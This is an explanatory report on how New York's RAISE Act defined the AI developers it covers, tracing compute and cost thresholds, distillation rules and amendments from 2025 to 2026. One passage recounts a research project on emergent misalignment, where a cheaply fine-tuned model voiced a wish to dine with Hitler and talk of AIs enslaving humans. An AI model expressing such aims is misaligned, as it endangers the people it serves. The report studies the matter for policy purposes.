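# How New York's RAISE Act defined the AI developers it covers, from 2025 to 2026

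## What decides whom an AI law covers, and how New York amends a bill

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law that puts safety duties on the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. Two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025. Gounardes's announcement that day, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), described it as "a new floor for AI safety". Three months later, Hochul signed a heavily rewritten version that closely follows a California law, SB 53, according to law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The rewritten Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Covered developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety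 incidents within 72 hours. The largest of them must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

All of these duties depend on defined terms. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version both chambers passed in June 2025, barred a "large developer" from using or releasing a frontier model when the risk of "critical harm" was unreasonable. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through a model acting on its own. The ban applied only to large developers. A company that fell just short of the definition could have released an equally risky model and would have had no duty under the Act to write a safety plan or report incidents, though other laws would still have applied.

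The same goes for most businesses that use AI. Companies that only deploy, host or build applications on other people's models are not "frontier developers" under the rewritten Act, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). For example, a bank that runs its customer service on a rented model has no duties under the Act, however much it depends on that model.

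A law's coverage threshold is the measurable line that determines which models or companies the law's duties apply to. New York's lawmakers have written the RAISE Act's threshold three different ways since March 2025.

### Training, computation and distillation

An AI model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts these weights. A computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For instance, multiplying a weight by an input and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations.

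Every version of the RAISE Act has a threshold of 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A definition in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, helps show how large that number is. The bill's text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines a "computing cluster" as a set of networked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that maximum would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the threshold if it ran at full speed without a pause. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

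The threshold is a total number of operations, not a speed, so a cluster one-tenth as fast can still cross it by running for 116 days. The law blog Inside Global Tech mistakenly gave SB 1047's figure as operations "per second".

A training run is one stretch of training that starts from a model's initial weights and ends when the model is finished or abandoned. Developers usually need more than one. Suppose a company trains twenty small test models to settle on a design, starts a full-size model, gives up after two weeks because it is learning badly, and starts again with different settings. That makes 22 runs, and only the last, called the final training run, produces the finished model. The company may exceed a legal threshold only if the other 21 count toward it, and New York's lawmakers changed their wording on this point between March and June 2025.

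Training can also continue after a model is finished. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model's weights using additional data, as when a company trains a general-purpose model further on legal documents.

Knowledge distillation transfers abilities from a large model to a smaller one. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill as Bores introduced it, applies the term to any "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities. Supervised learning is training on examples paired with the desired answers. For example, a company might ask its largest model a million questions, store the answers, and train a small model, called a distilled model, to reproduce them.

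Distillation complicates a law based on training compute. The larger model has already done the compute-intensive learning, so the smaller one can be trained with well under 10^26 operations and still do much of what a model above that threshold can do.

### What a threshold can measure

Lawmakers can't easily measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists, so they use measures that tend to accompany danger. Versions of the RAISE Act have used computation, money spent on training, and company revenue.

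Computation is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training, from the size of the model and the planned length of training. But it can miss a small model that gained dangerous abilities through distillation or specialized training in a field such as biology.

The amount a developer spends on training roughly indicates whether it can afford to comply, but a spending threshold can miss a model because computing has become cheaper. If cloud prices halve, a training run that would have cost $120 million costs $60 million, and the developer falls below a $100 million threshold with the same model.

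A revenue test measures the company rather than the model. California legislators added one to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. But such a test can miss a young company that uses its investors' money to train a very large model before it has many customers.

A law's coverage also depends on whether it joins its tests with "and" or "or". Each test added with "and" can only shrink the group of developers covered, while each test added with "or" can only enlarge it. For example, a rule that requires both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs would not cover a model trained with twice that computation for $80 million.

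New York's original pairing of 10^26 operations with $100 million came from California's SB 1047. The two bills' wording is nearly identical, and Ryan (2025), in *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill*, traced the RAISE Act to "lessons learned" from the Californian attempt. SB 1047's computation figure matched one in a federal executive order on AI, and its cost test was meant to exclude small companies' models, as Inside Global Tech explained. An earlier draft of SB 1047 was broader, covering models above 10^26 operations or with abilities similar to what that much computation would have produced in 2024. The blogger thezvi wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that replacing the "or" clause with an additional cost test "severely weakens" the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it in September 2024, partly because of its thresholds. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California,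 2024) objected to a focus on only the most expensive and largest models, since "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". New York's bill appeared six months later with the same two tests, plus a clause on distilled models that partly addressed his objection.

### How a New York bill changes

Both chambers of New York's legislature, the Assembly and the Senate, must pass an identical version of a bill before it can go to the governor, according to the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process*. Sponsors therefore tend to introduce matching "same-as" bills in the two chambers. Bores introduced Assembly bill 6453 on March 5, 2025, and Gounardes introduced Senate bill 6953 on March 27, which is why the Act goes by two bill numbers. When one chamber has passed its bill, the other can substitute that bill for its own and vote on it. The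 Assembly did this on June 12, 2025, according to the timeline on PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*.

When legislators amend a bill, it keeps its number but gains a letter. The first amended printing is the A print, the second the B print, and so on. The Senate's A print of the RAISE Act dates from June 3, 2025 and its B print from June 9, and the two differ on which distilled models count. The date at the top of the page doesn't show which version a print is, so the letter is worth checking. The B print still carries March 27, the day Gounardes introduced the original.

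Once both chambers have passed a bill, the governor can sign or veto it, and a two-thirds vote in each chamber overrides a veto. The governor usually has ten days to act, not counting Sundays, but those days begin only when the bill reaches the governor, which can be months after it passes. The watchdog group Reinvent Albany explains in *The Bill Passed* that the governor's office calls up bills in batches over the second half of the year, typically leaving the most contentious until last. The RAISE Act passed in June, reached Hochul on December 9, and became law ten days later.

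A governor can also sign a bill and have it changed afterward through a chapter amendment. Each signed bill gets a chapter number in that year's laws (the RAISE Act is Chapter 699 of 2025). A chapter amendment is a separate bill, with its own number, that changes the new chapter on terms agreed at signing. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) gives an invented example. The legislature votes to cut a campaign contribution limit from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but wants to avoid the bad press of a veto, and signs it in exchange for a promise that lawmakers will pass a second bill setting the limit at $12,000. The limit is $2,000 until the governor signs that second bill. Such talks take place in private, and the promise is not legally binding, though Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which anyone had broken one.

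The RAISE Act followed this process. Hochul attached a memo to her December signature that listed concerns and, as Cooley reports, made the signature conditional on an agreement to amend. The amending bill was introduced in the Assembly on January 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and in the Senate two days later. It passed its second chamber on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27. Although a chapter amendment can be as small as a corrected cross-reference, this one, as the New York State Senate (2026) printed it, repealed the Act's entire article in the General Business Law and replaced it with a new one.

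The version that Hochul signed in December was set to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. By a simple count, that was March 19, 2026, eight days before she signed the replacement. For those eight days, at least on paper, New York had a spending test in force that the governor and legislative leaders had already agreed to drop.

Three versions matter for the question of coverage:

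- March 2025 text: Assembly bill 6453 as Bores introduced it on March 5, 2025, with the test of 10^26 operations and $100 million.
- June 2025 text: the B print (A6453-B and S6953-B), which both chambers passed on June 12, 2025 and Hochul signed on December 19, 2025. It added a separate $5 million floor for distilled models.
- 2026 text: the Act as rewritten by the chapter amendment (A9449 and S8828), which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. It uses California's definitions, with lines at 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

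## March 2025: the $100 million test in the bill as introduced

Bores's bill determined coverage in three steps. It set out how to price the computing that goes into training a model, used that price to define a "frontier model", and used a company's spending on frontier models to define a "large developer". Nearly all of the bill's duties fell on large developers. They had to write and publish a safety plan (a "safety and security protocol" in the bill), hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general.

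### How the definitions fit together

The New York State Assembly's printed version of the bill defined compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute used in training a model", calculated at average US cloud prices when training began. It let developers calculate this cost themselves, requiring only that they do so reasonably.

The calculated cost could be far from what the company actually paid. A company that trains on its own chips might pay much less per hour than a cloud customer, but it had to count every hour at the cloud price. A developer in another country had to use American prices. If cloud prices fell by a third during a six-month run, the compute cost stayed the same, because the bill used the price at the start of the run. Salaries and training data didn't count.

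This wording left open whether failed and earlier runs counted. Under the June 2025 text, as printed by the New York State Senate, only the final training run counted. The phrase "average market prices" was also vague, because cloud companies charge less per hour for chips on long contracts than for chips rented by the hour. For example, the compute cost of a run that took 80 million hours of chip time would be $120 million at a public list price of $1.50 an hour, above the $100 million threshold, but $88 million at a long-contract price of $1.10, below it.

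The bill defined a frontier model in two ways. The first covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered any model made from one of those by knowledge distillation, if it had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the original. The second definition set no minimum cost, so a model distilled for $300 would qualify if it met that condition.

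The larger model could belong to someone else, but it had to be an ordinary frontier model, so a model distilled only from another distilled model didn't count.

A large developer was a person that had trained at least one frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total training frontier models. "Person" included companies and any "group of persons acting in concert", so a company couldn't easily stay under $100 million by splitting its training among subsidiaries. The term did not include government bodies.

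Anyone who has trained one ordinary frontier model meets both conditions, because that model alone cost more than $100 million. The conditions therefore make a difference only to companies whose frontier models are all distilled models. Some invented companies show how this works:

| What the company has trained | Spending on frontier models | Large developer? |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $150 million | $150 million | Yes |
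| Ten models, each with 2 × 10^26 operations and costing $95 million | $0 | No |
| One distilled frontier model costing $6 million | $6 million | No |
| 17 distilled frontier models costing $6 million each | $102 million | Yes |
| 25 distilled frontier models costing $4.5 million each | $112.5 million | No |

The company with ten models has spent $950 million training them, all above 10^26 operations, but has no duties under the bill. None of the models cost more than $100 million to train, so none is a frontier model and none of the spending counts toward the total.

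The $5 million condition had very little effect. It could exclude only a company that had spent more than $100 million on distilled models but no more than $5 million on any one of them, which would require at least 21 models.

In a May 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *The RAISE Act*, Bores said the distillation clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek", a Chinese AI company. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) recounts that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of training its model on ChatGPT's output. Bores thought the DeepSeek model that had drawn attention would fall outside the bill, because the OpenAI model behind it had used fewer than 10^26 operations. A similar future model distilled from a larger one would be covered.

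That holds only if the company behind it has also spent $100 million. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, recalled that DeepSeek had put the cost of its V3 model at about $6 million. A company would need 17 distilled models at that price to become a large developer, as in the table. Bores stressed in the same interview that the $100 million total was "its own threshold". He also described $5 million as a minimum for each distilled model, but the March 2025 text had no such minimum. In the transcript, Bores gives the 10^26 figure in "parameters", another word for weights, but the bill counted operations.

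The lack of a minimum cost mattered more for companies that were already large developers. Every distilled version of their largest models, however cheap, was also a frontier model, and they needed a safety plan in place before releasing it. Companies often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their flagship models, and MultiState gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples.

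Some readers thought the test could also cover companies it wasn't meant for. One commenter on Zvi's *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a blog post about the bill, imagined a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialized models, including one that cost $5 million. The commenter feared that the whole fund would be covered if an intern then spent a couple of hundred dollars distilling Meta's largest Llama model. It wouldn't have been, because the specialized models weren't frontier models, so the fund would have spent only a couple of hundred dollars on frontier models.

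### When the operations decide and when the cost decides

An ordinary frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. The price of computing determined which threshold was harder to reach, and so which one decided whether a model qualified.

Take Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies have used to train AI models, and assume it performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. Then 10^26 operations take:

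10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours

$100 million ÷ 69.4 million chip-hours ≈ $1.44 per chip-hour

At $1.44 an hour, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. At any higher price, every model above 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the cost test changes nothing, but at any lower price, a model can exceed 10^26 operations and still fail the cost test.

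| Price per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations needed to pass both lines | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 10^26 | Operations |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 | Operations |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 | Both |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 | Cost |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 | Cost |

The crossing point depends on the assumed chip speed. It falls to about $1.08 an hour if a developer gets 3 × 10^14 operations per second from each chip, and rises to $1.80 at 5 × 10^14.

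Better chips also change which models meet the cost test, so hourly prices are a poor guide over time. Suppose a new chip does three times the H100's work per hour and rents for $4, when the H100 rents for $2. The hourly price has doubled, but 10^26 operations now take about 23 million chip-hours and cost $93 million. The same model would be a frontier model if its developer trained it on H100s, but not if it used the new chip. As the price per operation falls, the cost test exempts larger and larger models. In June 2025, another commenter on Zvi's post warned that the loophole might get "easier to exploit as hardware becomes cheaper".

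In mid-2025 the operations threshold seems to have been the main limit on which models the bill would cover. Zvi, drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch, thought xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only model yet above 10^26 operations. If so, nearly every other model fell outside the definition however much it cost, and the bill would at first have covered fewer companies than people assumed. MultiState had listed five likely targets: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

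### Duties and fines that depended on compute cost

A company became a large developer only once it had trained a frontier model, so the bill included a clause for first-time developers, who would otherwise have had no duties while training their first one. Anyone who set out to train a frontier model that would make them a large developer "if completed as planned" had to write a safety plan before training, publish it with suitable redactions, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general. This plan could leave out the detailed descriptions of how the company would test the model.

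Suppose a company with no frontier models plans a training run of 80 million H100-hours. At the speed assumed above, that is about 1.15 × 10^26 operations, and at $2 an hour it costs $160 million. The company has to publish a plan before it starts. The definition uses the price at the start of training, which the company can look up, so it has to forecast only the amount of computing.

The clause depended on what the company planned. A developer that budgeted $90 million but spent $110 million would have had no duty to publish anything before training. If the model had also passed 10^26 operations, the company would have become a large developer when it finished the model, and its first yearly audit would have been due 90 days after that, or when the law took effect if that was later.

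Each year, large developers also had to send the attorney general an updated total of the compute cost of all their frontier models, along with the auditor's report. The state could then see how much each covered company was spending on compute, but it could not use these reports to find companies that should have been covered and weren't, because companies below the threshold did not have to report.

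The total compute cost of a developer's frontier models also determined the maximum fines. For breaking the rules on safety plans, audits, incident reports or unsafe releases, the attorney general could seek up to 5% of that total for a first violation and up to 15% for later ones. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, put these fines at $5 million to $15 million. Those are the maximums for a company that had spent $100 million, the least a large developer could have spent if it trained its own models. A company that had spent $1 billion would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

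The percentages applied to the cost "as reported by the large developer", so choosing a low cloud price for the calculation would have reduced a developer's maximum fine. The bill limited this by requiring a reasonable assessment and banning knowingly false statements. It didn't specify what a court should do about a developer that had never reported a cost, even though failing to report was itself a violation.

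In the A print, the New York State Senate replaced the percentage fines with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. It also dropped the yearly cost report but kept the $5 million and $100 million conditions. The earlier maximums were 5% and 15% of compute cost, so the change raised the maximum fines for companies with less than $200 million in compute cost and lowered them for companies with more.

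### Universities and buyers of models

The bill did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research. A university could have spent $150 million training a model for research and had no duties under the bill, but the exemption would not have covered a commercial AI service that it also ran. A nonprofit laboratory without accreditation had no exemption.

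Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that the bill was aimed at the temptation to skip a safety plan under commercial pressure, and that academic researchers don't face the same temptation. Nine opponents of the bill, mostly trade associations and policy groups, attacked the exemption in R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a letter dated May 12. They read the exemption as covering Empire AI, a New York project to support AI research at the state's universities, and asked why any model should be exempt if such models are inherently dangerous. Bores's reason only partly answers their objection. A university may have less reason to rush a release, but someone could still steal its model or use it to do harm.

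The bill also made a buyer the large developer if the seller transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself. The buyer took on the duties from then on, even if it had spent nothing on training. Without this rule, a company could have sold its model to a new firm that had never trained one and so had no duties. Licensing a model didn't count as a transfer, and neither did downloading one that its developer had published, because the developer keeps some rights in both cases.

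Read literally, the rule could make a small firm a large developer if it bought the full rights to a cheap distilled model, even if neither the buyer nor the seller had spent close to $100 million. The phrase "the large developer" suggests that the drafters were thinking of sellers that were already large developers. The bill also left unclear whether a seller's past spending still counted toward its own $100 million total after the sale.

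### Why $100 million, and the first objections

Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that he kept SB 1047's $100 million figure to leave out startups, because critics of earlier AI regulation had complained that it would sweep in small companies. He estimated that the bill would cover fewer than ten companies, or perhaps ten or slightly more. Almost all would be public companies, with a few very well-funded exceptions. Before introducing the bill, he twice sent drafts to five or six major AI companies and changed it in response to their comments.

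The May 12 letter still argued that the bill would fall hardest on "upstart model developers", and pointed to the more than 2,000 AI startups in New York. But Salib (2025), who is skeptical of most AI regulation, argued in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* that very few startups spend nine figures on computing, and that one that does can probably afford to write a safety plan and follow it. The letter's concern is valid for a small group of companies, though. Because the threshold measured spending, a young company with rich investors and hardly any revenue could cross it.

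Rinehart used several leading language models to estimate, from the text of the bill, how many hours such a company would spend on compliance. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. They are weak evidence, since they were guesses and varied widely. But even 2,810 hours at $200 an hour comes to $562,000, or about 0.6% of the $100 million that a company would have spent on training before it had to comply in full. The outside auditor's fee would be extra.

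In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, Frazier (2025) worried that companies just below the threshold might spend money preparing for duties they didn't yet have. Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, also argued that a $10 million fine could be a minor expense for a large company and ruinous for a smaller laboratory. Salib answered that objections like these apply to almost any law. That seems right about the costs of preparing, since any threshold creates them. The complaint about fines applies much better to the fixed sums than to the March 2025 text, which set fines as a percentage of a company's training costs. The industry letter had objected that those percentages penalized the spending that drives AI research.

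The AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source AI developers and researchers, called the operations count "a bad proxy for actual risk" because efficient small models already compete with the largest ones. The bill's distillation clause did not cover small models that became capable through better training methods or data.

The distillation clause in the March 2025 text included only smaller models trained to have similar abilities to a larger one, and their makers did not have full duties until they passed $100 million. A startup that built an app on a frontier model, or adjusted one with its own data, was not distilling it. Opponents sometimes overstated how far the clause went. The AI Alliance warned of obligations on companies that "build AI derived from frontier models", and Rinehart wrote that the rules extended to models built on top of covered ones.

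Bores told Labenz that if industry and academia agreed on a better way to define a frontier model than the bill's, "we're happy to swap that out". He said New York's chapter amendments would allow this even after the legislature had passed the bill.

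## Spring 2025: a $5 million floor for distilled models and a narrower count of cost

The legislature amended the bill twice before passing it on June 12, 2025. The amendments kept the two main figures, 10^26 operations and $100 million, but changed which distilled models counted and how developers had to calculate their costs. Most of these changes narrowed the bill's reach.

### When the wording changed

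Open States' *S 6953* (2025), which tracks the Senate bill, lists the A print on June 3 and the B print on June 9. The Assembly amended its bill first in its Science and Technology committee and then in its Codes committee. Its prints all carry the original date of March 5, so the Assembly's changes can be dated only to between March and June. The definitions in the New York State Assembly's B print match those in the Senate's B print word for word.

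By June 3, according to its prints of the bill, the New York State Senate had told developers to use published cloud prices, limited the bill to models with a connection to New York, and dropped the yearly cost report and an exception for federal contracts. But the bill still included the $5 million condition in the definition of a large developer, defined compute cost as the cost of "training a model", and required first-time developers to write a safety plan before they began training. The B print changed all three provisions on June 9.

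Summaries of the bill often mix up the versions. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* discussed the amendments but still described any smaller model distilled from a larger one as a frontier model. Commenters on Zvi's post about the bill cited two different definitions to each other until one noticed that the Senate website's full-text link led to an old version.

### The $5 million moves from the developer to the model

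The June 2025 text moved the $5 million figure from the definition of a large developer to the definition of a frontier model. A distilled model, which had no minimum cost in March, now counted as a frontier model only if its own compute cost "exceeds five million dollars". A large developer was anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

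Moving the $5 million figure from the developer definition to the model definition had a large effect on cheap distilled models. Its removal from the developer definition had no effect, because every frontier model now cost more than $5 million.

Suppose a lab spends $300 million training a model with well over 10^26 operations, then $1 million distilling a smaller model with similar capabilities from it. Under the March 2025 text, both would be frontier models, and the lab would need a safety plan, test records and safeguards before releasing either one. Under the June 2025 text, only the large model would be a frontier model. The lab could release the small one without meeting those requirements and wouldn't have to report the theft of the small model's weights.

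Read literally, the June 2025 text still required the lab to have a safety plan for its $300 million model before using it to train a $1 million model. The lab needed the plan before deploying the large model, and the text defined "deploy" to include almost any use of a frontier model except training or developing that model, evaluating frontier models, and complying with the law. Distilling the small model fits none of these exceptions. The plan had to explain how the lab would test whether someone could use the large model to create "another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A $1 million distilled model wasn't a frontier model, so the plan didn't have to address the creation of one. The New York State Assembly's March version had said "another foundation model", a looser term that the bill never defined.

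The floor also changed how companies reached the $100 million total. For example, a company might have distilled 26 models from another company's frontier model, all with capabilities similar to the original's, where one cost $6 million and the other 25 cost $4 million each.

| | March 2025 text | June 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Models that count as frontier models | 26 | 1 |
| Spending that counts toward $100 million | $106 million | $6 million |
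| Large developer? | Yes | No |

Under the March text, the $6 million model met the $5 million condition, and all 26 models counted toward the total. Under the June text, the 25 cheaper models no longer counted. If the company had instead divided the same $106 million equally among 17 models, each would have cost about $6.2 million, and the company would have been a large developer under both texts. A company that relied on distillation could therefore stay outside the June definition by training many cheap models instead of fewer expensive ones.

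Bores had described the minimum for each distilled model in May 2025, before it was in the bill. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "20 knowledge distillations" at $5 million each could make a company a large developer, though each would actually have to cost slightly more than $5 million. The B print made the bill's wording match his account, so the change may have been meant to correct a drafting mistake rather than to make a concession to industry.

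The hedge fund was safe without the new floor because its specialized models weren't frontier models, though the commenter on Zvi's post who worried about the fund and its intern thought the floor was "very important" for protecting it. The intern's model would also count as a distilled model under the bill only if its capabilities were similar to those of Meta's largest Llama model, and it's doubtful that anyone could reproduce most of those for a couple of hundred dollars.

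The $5 million floor would have helped a fund that had also trained its own $150 million model with more than 10^26 operations. That fund would have been a large developer under both texts, but only the March 2025 text could have required it to have a safety plan for the intern's model before using that model.

### Why $5 million?

Neither the bill nor Bores's interview explains why the floor is $5 million. The clause was largely a response to DeepSeek, whose V3 model had a reported cost of slightly less than $6 million. A $5 million floor would cover a model with that cost if its teacher (the larger model it learned from) qualified, but a $10 million floor would not. This is a plausible reason for the figure, though no one involved in the bill appears to have confirmed it.

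The $5 million floor mainly helped companies that were large developers anyway. A host of a podcast by the law firm Paul, Weiss guessed that the definition was "trying to avoid targeting startups or academic researchers", but the $100 million total and the university exemption already protected most of them, so that aim can't fully explain the floor.

DeepSeek's figure is also a poor guide to the cost of developing such a model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that it excludes the cost of training R1, a more powerful DeepSeek model that they name as V3's teacher. DeepSeek had not reported that cost. Bores instead named OpenAI's o1 as the teacher. If the teacher was R1, V3 would still have been outside the bill unless R1 had itself passed both 10^26 operations and $100 million.

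Zvi asked o3-pro, an OpenAI model, how many distilled models had cost more than $5 million by June 2025. Its answer was probably none, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception, and it predicted that about six companies besides the leading labs would pass $5 million by 2029. Zvi named Cohere, Databricks and Perplexity as its candidates. A language model's guess is weak evidence, but if this one was roughly right, the distillation clause covered almost no existing models when the bill passed. Even after passing $5 million, each of the six companies would have had no duties until it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models.

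A spending floor also makes sense only if cheap training is less worrying, which isn't always true. Labenz told Bores about a research project on "emergent misalignment" to which he had made a small contribution. The team fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure code for about $25. The resulting model's answers included a wish to have dinner with Hitler and talk of AIs enslaving humans. Labenz told the story to show how much freedom the bill left to people with small budgets, but it shows equally well how little money it takes to change a model's behavior. Neither version of the bill would have counted the model as distilled, because the team fine-tuned an existing model rather than training a smaller one to match it.

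### What the law counted as distillation

The definition of knowledge distillation stayed the same in every print of the bill. It required supervised learning, a smaller model and "similar or equivalent capabilities", and the teacher model still had to be an ordinary frontier model. A distilled model that failed any of these conditions could go uncovered.

A company can also train a small model with reinforcement learning. The small model writes its own answers, a large model grades them, and the company adjusts the small model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The small model still learns from the large one, but probably not through a "supervised learning technique", because it isn't given answers to copy. Developers often combine supervised and reinforcement learning, and the bill did not say how much of the training had to be supervised.

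The new model also had to be smaller than the original model. A company that trained a model of the same size on a competitor's answers was not distilling under the bill's definition, however closely the result matched the original. The bill didn't say how to measure size. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each input, so one model can have more weights than another and still need less computation to answer a question.

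Zvi considered the requirement of similar capabilities a serious limit on the clause. The bill set no test for similarity, so developers would have had to judge it themselves. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that the clause was about smaller models with "similar performance and as broad performance" as the original. On that reading, the clause would not cover a small model that matched its teacher in biology but was much worse at everything else. Newsom had warned about small, specialized models like that in his veto message the year before.

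The requirement for the teacher model left out models distilled in two steps. Suppose a lab trains model A for $200 million, with more than 10^26 operations. It distills model B from A for $20 million and then distills model C from B for $15 million. A and B are frontier models, but C isn't, even if it is almost as capable as A. If the lab adds some of A's answers to C's training data, C probably counts as a frontier model too.

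This requirement would have been hard to apply for a company that distilled another company's model, because whether the new model counted depended on how much computation and money had gone into the original. Developers often keep those figures secret, and the bill did not require them to publish either one.

New York's bill also didn't clearly cover fine-tuned models. As Casper and colleagues note, California's SB 1047 had a second threshold for developers who further trained a model that the bill already covered. New York's bill had no such threshold, and Bores told Labenz that the distillation clause didn't cover "post training modification". If a company downloaded the weights of a frontier model and spent $50 million on further training, the result would be the same size as the original, so it wouldn't be a distilled model. It could be an ordinary frontier model only if the original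 developer's operations and costs also counted toward it, and the bill didn't say whether they did.

### Only the final training run

The March 2025 text calculated compute cost from the computing used "in training a model". The June 2025 text narrowed this to "the final training run of a model", which excluded experiments, failed runs and earlier versions.

Suppose a company uses 60 million H100-hours on runs it abandons, then 70 million on the run that produces its finished model. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the final run takes just over 10^26 operations. If the average cloud price is $1 an hour, the abandoned runs cost $60 million and the final run $70 million.

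Under a broad reading of the March 2025 text, the compute cost is $130 million, so the model is a frontier model and the company is a large developer. Under the June 2025 text, the compute cost is $70 million and the company has no duties. The March wording was vague enough that the company could have argued for $70 million then too, but the June wording removed the ambiguity.

The same rule applied to the $5 million floor, because the floor also used compute cost. If a company spent $3 million on failed attempts at distillation and $4 million on the attempt that worked, the model's compute cost was $4 million, so it fell below the floor. The cost of producing the teacher model's answers might not have counted toward the total either, if the company had generated and stored them before the run began.

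AI companies use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, from March 2026, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that, or 10%, paid for the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments at different scales, artificial training data, basic research and other work. Epoch AI has also written that the same pattern appears at other AI labs.

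Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs itself and calls its figures for OpenAI's research spending "quite uncertain" because they rest on projections reported by the news site The Information. The same article gives two reported amounts for 2024 that add up to $4 billion, not $5 billion. With the lower total, the final runs' share rises only to 12.5%, so the main finding holds.

The estimate shows how much a lab could spend before it reached the threshold. If a lab devotes 10% of its research computing to final runs, it has to spend more than $1 billion on that computing before any single final run can cost more than $100 million. The estimate doesn't show that the June wording cut measured costs by 90%. Much of the spending on basic research and data generation might not have counted in March either, because neither is clearly part of "training a model". Some of the spending also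 went toward models that OpenAI hadn't yet released.

There is a reasonable case for counting only the final run. Two companies that finish with the same model pose roughly the same risk, even if one wasted $60 million on the way. The rule also keeps a small company from crossing the threshold because of an expensive mistake. Epoch points out that if most of the money goes into finding out what works, a competitor that learns this from others can copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. Counting all the experiments would make the first company's model look far more expensive than an equally capable copy.

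Casper and colleagues argue for the opposite rule. They would count everything a developer spends on computing for a model, including discarded versions and the training of a teacher model, and exempt only resources that others have made freely available and work done purely for safety. They don't discuss New York's bill, but they criticize a similar approach in guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They worry that developers will shift work into whatever the rules leave out. For example, a company could train four versions of a model at $70 million each and release the best one. It would have spent $280 million, but the released model's final run would have cost $70 million.

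That worry seems justified, because the bill never defined a training run. A developer might train a model for $70 million, save the weights, and resume two months later with new data for another $50 million. If this is one run, it costs $120 million and the model is over the threshold. If it is two, the final run costs $50 million. The first reading is more sensible, since the finished model depends on both stages, but a developer with a strong financial reason to prefer the second could argue for it.

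Reinforcement learning raises the same question for many ordinary models. Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and many then add reinforcement learning. If pretraining costs $80 million and reinforcement learning costs $30 million, the model is over the threshold only if the two stages belong to the same run. Epoch AI defines the final training run as the one that "produced the version OpenAI released", which suggests including both stages. The bill had no such definition, and the answer matters more as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

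### Published prices

The March 2025 text valued computing at "average market prices". The Senate's A print changed this to "average published market prices", so private discounts no longer counted, and the June 2025 text kept the new wording. Since cloud companies usually charge their largest customers less than published prices, the change could raise a developer's calculated compute cost.

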